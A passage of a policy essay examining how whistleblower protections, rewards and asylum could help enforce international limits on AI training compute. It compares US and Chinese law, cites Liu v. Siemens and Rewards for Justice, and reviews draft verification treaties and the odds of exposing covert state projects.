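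Rewards based on fines stop working too. A government that fined its own agency would only move money from one public account to another. Qui tam suits don't help either, because officials who ordered the run can't easily claim that a contractor deceived them about it. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US federal agencies, can pay an employee whose report of fraud or waste saves money, but only up to $10,000 or 1% of the saving, whichever is less. Even the full $10,000 is only 1% of the engineer's expected loss of $1 million.

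Some government insiders report wrongdoing anyway. In 43% of the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, a government body was at fault, and intelligence was the most common industry, at 20%. The sample leaves out everyone who kept quiet.

### Classified projects in the United States

Suppose the engineer works for a contractor that is training a model above the cap for an American intelligence agency. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, she can report an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law in a classified intelligence activity, to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the report is credible. The head of the agency or the Director of National Intelligence then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects her report, she can contact the committees herself, but she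 must first give notice and follow official instructions on how to do so securely.

If a whistleblower reported on day 30 of the run, the congressional committees should hear about it by day 51, which is much faster than an SEC investigation. The committees can question officials, threaten the agency's budget and try to persuade the rest of Congress to act, but they can't order anyone to switch off the machines.

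Officials can also withhold a report. In August 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible within the 14 days allowed, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers advised that it was not an "urgent concern". The congressional intelligence committees received it 44 days after the officer filed it, and only after a public dispute. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general for political reasons, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025.

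Federal law forbids intelligence agencies to punish employees for lawful reports to inspectors general, agency heads or the intelligence committees. Congress extended this protection to contractors' staff in 2018. The protection covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as violations, so the engineer could report a dangerous run that broke no rule. On this point she would have more protection than a private developer's employee who relies on California's general law.

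Enforcement is much weaker, however. She generally can't take a claim under this law to court. Instead, an inspector general investigates, a panel of three inspectors general can review the result, and the head of the agency decides whether to follow the panel's recommendation. The agency might also revoke her security clearance, which she needs to work on any classified project. The law forbids this in retaliation, but judges rarely second-guess clearance decisions.

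A whistleblower on a secret government project who goes outside official channels risks prison. The US Espionage Act allows up to ten years for each count of wilfully giving national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it, and has no public-interest defence. Reality Winner received five years and three months for leaking a single document. The maximum is life imprisonment or, in some cases, death for passing defence information to a foreign government with reason to believe it would help that country.

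Secrecy laws create a problem for any treaty that invites insiders to report to an international body. An American who told foreign inspectors about a classified training run could be committing a serious crime, even if the run breached the treaty. Congress would have to authorise such reports explicitly. An executive order already forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law, but an employee who discloses information because she believes it was improperly classified can still face prosecution.

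### Rewards and secrecy in Chinese law

China also encourages its citizens to report wrongdoing, and sometimes pays them. Its constitution gives citizens the right to report unlawful acts by officials and forbids retaliation against them, and its criminal code allows up to seven years in prison for officials who retaliate. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to reward and strictly protect insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks. Under rules from 2021, market regulators pay whistleblowers 1 to 5 percent of the resulting penalty, up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). The Ministry of State Security, which handles counter-intelligence, has had its own reward program for reports of threats to national security since 2022, with top-tier rewards starting at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

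If China adopted a compute cap and had market regulators enforce it, an engineer in Shenzhen could use the 2021 program to report a private company that broke the cap. If the project were state-backed, she could cite her constitutional right to report officials, but the same party leadership would have authority over the project, the investigators and the courts. China has no equivalent of a congressional committee that the opposition might control.

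If a whistleblower in China told a foreign government or an international body, none of the rewards or protections would help her. China treats scientific and technological secrets as state secrets when their release could harm national security. Supplying state secrets to anyone abroad normally carries five to ten years in prison, rising to life in especially serious cases, and the death penalty is possible in the gravest. Disclosing them within China carries up to seven years. A colleague who noticed what she was doing could also claim a reward for reporting her under the Ministry of State Security's program.

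The Chinese government might pay a Chinese citizen who discovered a secret American project, if it regarded the project as a threat to China. American prosecutors would treat any American who had told her about the project as a spy. Each country is therefore likely to reward people who expose its rival's secret projects and punish people who expose its own.

### What one country can offer insiders in another

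A government can more easily pay a foreign whistleblower than protect their job. Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer at a Chinese subsidiary of the German company Siemens, alleged that colleagues were making corrupt payments to sell medical equipment in China and North Korea. He said the company took away his duties and then fired him for reporting this internally. He sued in New York under the Dodd-Frank Act, since Siemens had shares listed there. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG* (2014), the Second Circuit ruled against him because the Act's protection against retaliation does not apply outside the United States, where everything important in his case had happened.

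The following month the SEC announced an award of more than $30 million, its largest at the time, to a whistleblower living in another country. It reasoned that a whistleblower can live anywhere, as long as the case succeeds and is brought in the United States under American securities law. Paying a foreign whistleblower from a penalty collected in America doesn't interfere with another country's employment law the way an American court would have if it had ordered Siemens to reinstate Liu in China.

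The SEC's approach would still be of little use against a foreign government's project, because it depends on someone paying a fine under American law, and a Chinese state laboratory would not pay one. SEC rules also bar awards to people who worked for a foreign government or one of its agencies when they obtained the information, which excludes many of the insiders who would know most.

The State Department's Rewards for Justice program fits better because it pays from public funds. It offers up to $10 million for information about certain foreign cyberattacks and interference in American elections, and more for information about some terrorist leaders. A foreign official can qualify if she didn't supply the information as part of her official duties. But the program covers only subjects that Congress has listed, and secret AI training is not one of them. Congress has widened the list before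 and could add breaches of an AI treaty. Payment would remain at the Secretary of State's discretion, so an insider who risked her life to report a breach could not sue if she were denied an award.

Money is also of little use to a whistleblower in prison, so helping whistleblowers relocate may matter more than paying them. Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which the United States reserves for informants. The law allows up to 200 a year for informants on criminal organisations and 50 for informants on terrorism. An engineer at a foreign state laboratory fits neither group well, so Congress would probably need to add a new category. Congress has passed similar laws before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, cites a 1949 law that lets the United States admit up to a hundred defectors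 a year with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists.

Asylum is less certain. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as political opinion. A host government could treat a trial for revealing secrets as ordinary law enforcement, and MIRI's draft acknowledges that the Convention may need an amendment or a supplement. The engineer would also normally have to reach another country before applying. Chinese employees with access to state secrets need permission to travel abroad, including for a time after they leave the job.

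Offers of asylum can also attract false reports. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany, claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The United States used his story to argue for invading Iraq in 2003, and he later admitted he had made it up. A false report about a foreign AI project could be just as dangerous, because MIRI's draft would allow military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. Governments should check an informant's account against chip and power records before acting on it, even if that takes time.

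### What draft treaties would ask of states

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, five of which include whistleblower protections. Three of those five show different ways a treaty could use insiders.

| Proposal | What states would have to do | Weight given to insiders |
|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Forbid retaliation, cancel secrecy contracts that block reports, offer asylum and safe travel | A "key source", alongside chip tracking, inspections and spying |
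| *Verification methods for international AI agreements* | Offer money, legal help, job protection and secure channels | One of ten methods |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Send staff on regular visits to the other side's inspectors | One of six layers, with "unclear effectiveness" |

MIRI's draft treaty has the broadest protections. It would cover suppliers, public officials and relatives as well as employees. Mistreating a whistleblower would breach the treaty, and other states could impose sanctions in response. The draft includes no reward. Its commentary suggests that states could add one, but warns that this might look like paying citizens to defect.

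Two of the draft's other provisions could undermine these promises. A technical body would receive reports and protect the identities of their senders, but it would also have to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered. A Chinese engineer's report about a Chinese project could therefore reach the Chinese government, and its contents might identify her even without her name. She would be safer reporting to the American government, which the draft also allows. The treaty should let the technical body withhold a report from the state accused in it.

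An inspection of a suspected site would also need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would at least be informative, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that states could agree to presume a violation when a country won't cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

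If the council agreed, the accused state would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. The draft's limit on training is 10^24 FLOP, which the 100,000-chip cluster in the engineer's case would reach in about seven hours. A covert cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 29 days, so if somebody told the inspectors where it was, they would have a better chance of catching the smaller project in time.

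*Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups whistleblowing with satellites and financial intelligence as a method that a country can use without its rival's consent. A country can offer payments and encrypted channels without that consent, but only the rival state can protect the job of an engineer who stays there. The paper's precedent is the SEC program, which paid $83 million to three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, but in that case a government was policing a bank rather than another state. The paper also concedes that a determined state could physically or digitally stop its employees from contacting anyone.

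*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes routine visits to solve that problem. The inspecting side would secure a building near the developer's offices, and the developer would have to send relevant staff there regularly. Everyone would stay for the same length of time so that the employer could not tell who had talked. Employees could also use a supervised computer to check what their employer had declared about their work. An engineer who knew nothing about a secret run might still notice that the declaration listed a job for her cluster that it had never done.

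A state could respond by keeping the secret team off the list or sending impostors. The paper argues that impostors would know about the deception and could report it themselves, and that inspectors could compare the list with published research and test whether people know their supposed jobs. These safeguards would work best against a project hidden inside a known company. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A sudden gap in a group like that would be noticeable, but a new team at a military base would not leave one.

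All of these plans depend on somebody in the accused country trusting a foreign promise more than she fears her own government. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that world leaders publicly declare it a serious offence to join a covert AI project, even on a superior's orders. Even if a leader running such a project made the declaration dishonestly, the people working on it would know that their orders contradicted the official position, and some might doubt that the leader would protect them if the project were discovered.

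### Whether a pause favours whoever hides best

If every open project stops, a hidden one gains on the rest of the world each month. Beri and Baker write that a country that cheats benefits from its rivals' restraint without giving anything up, so a country that expects others to cheat has a reason to cheat too. They argue that an international whistleblower program would make cheating less attractive by raising the chance of exposure.

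The Soviet biological weapons program is a discouraging precedent. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning such weapons and secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, but they had no senior insider's account until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The treaty had no inspections and offered informants no rewards or protection, and a treaty with these provisions might have exposed the program sooner. Still, the Soviet Union kept most of the program secret for about 15 years, far longer than an AI project would need.

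States also have ways of controlling staff that companies lack. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency began to require two people to approve sensitive decisions and monitored employees for unusual behaviour, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* During the Second World War, scientists on the American atomic bomb project lived on site at Los Alamos and had little contact with the outside world, but one of them, Klaus Fuchs, still passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. The isolation kept the secret from the public, but a rival's intelligence service still learned it, and a treaty partner would rely on the same kind of service.

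Chips are harder to hide than people's knowledge. Plan A is a proposed deal between the United States and China from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier chips, so the untracked 1.5% would be about 303,000, or three times as many as the engineer's cluster has. A single project is unlikely to hold them all, but a project with a tenth of them would still reach 10^26 FLOP in just over three months at the speed assumed earlier.

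A government could also spread its chips across smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. Smaller sites also employ fewer people, so there are fewer insiders to report a violation just as other methods of detection stop working.

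*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises Plan A's argument that a covert project built on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. That is plausible, but it depends on the open projects continuing under supervision, as Plan A intends. Under a complete pause, a slow hidden project could overtake them. The argument therefore supports a supervised slowdown better than a total halt. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty".

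Asylum and rewards could deter a state from cheating by making a secret project either harder to hide or slower to finish. Suppose a hidden project needs 200 people for two years, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of reporting it to a foreign government. By the earlier formula, the chance of at least one report is about 33%. If asylum and rewards raised each person's rate to 0.4%, the chance would be about 80%. The state could bring it back to about 33% by cutting the team to 50 people, but if the smaller team took four years instead of two, the chance would rise to about 55%, and rivals would have two more years to find the chips.

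These rates are invented, and nobody has measured how much an offer of asylum changes them. A report also doesn't guarantee a response, since a rival might keep quiet to protect its source or start a secret project of its own. AI systems that replace researchers would make small teams faster, which would weaken the deterrent over time.

Setting up a whistleblower program early could help more than offering larger rewards. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a treaty tracks every new chip from the factory, the only chips left to find are those that a state failed to declare when it joined. To hide a large number of them, the state would have to move and rewire them in the months around that date, using drivers, electricians and warehouse staff who have not been through years of security vetting. Governments that want to hear from these workers would need visas, payments and reporting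 channels ready before the first declarations are due.
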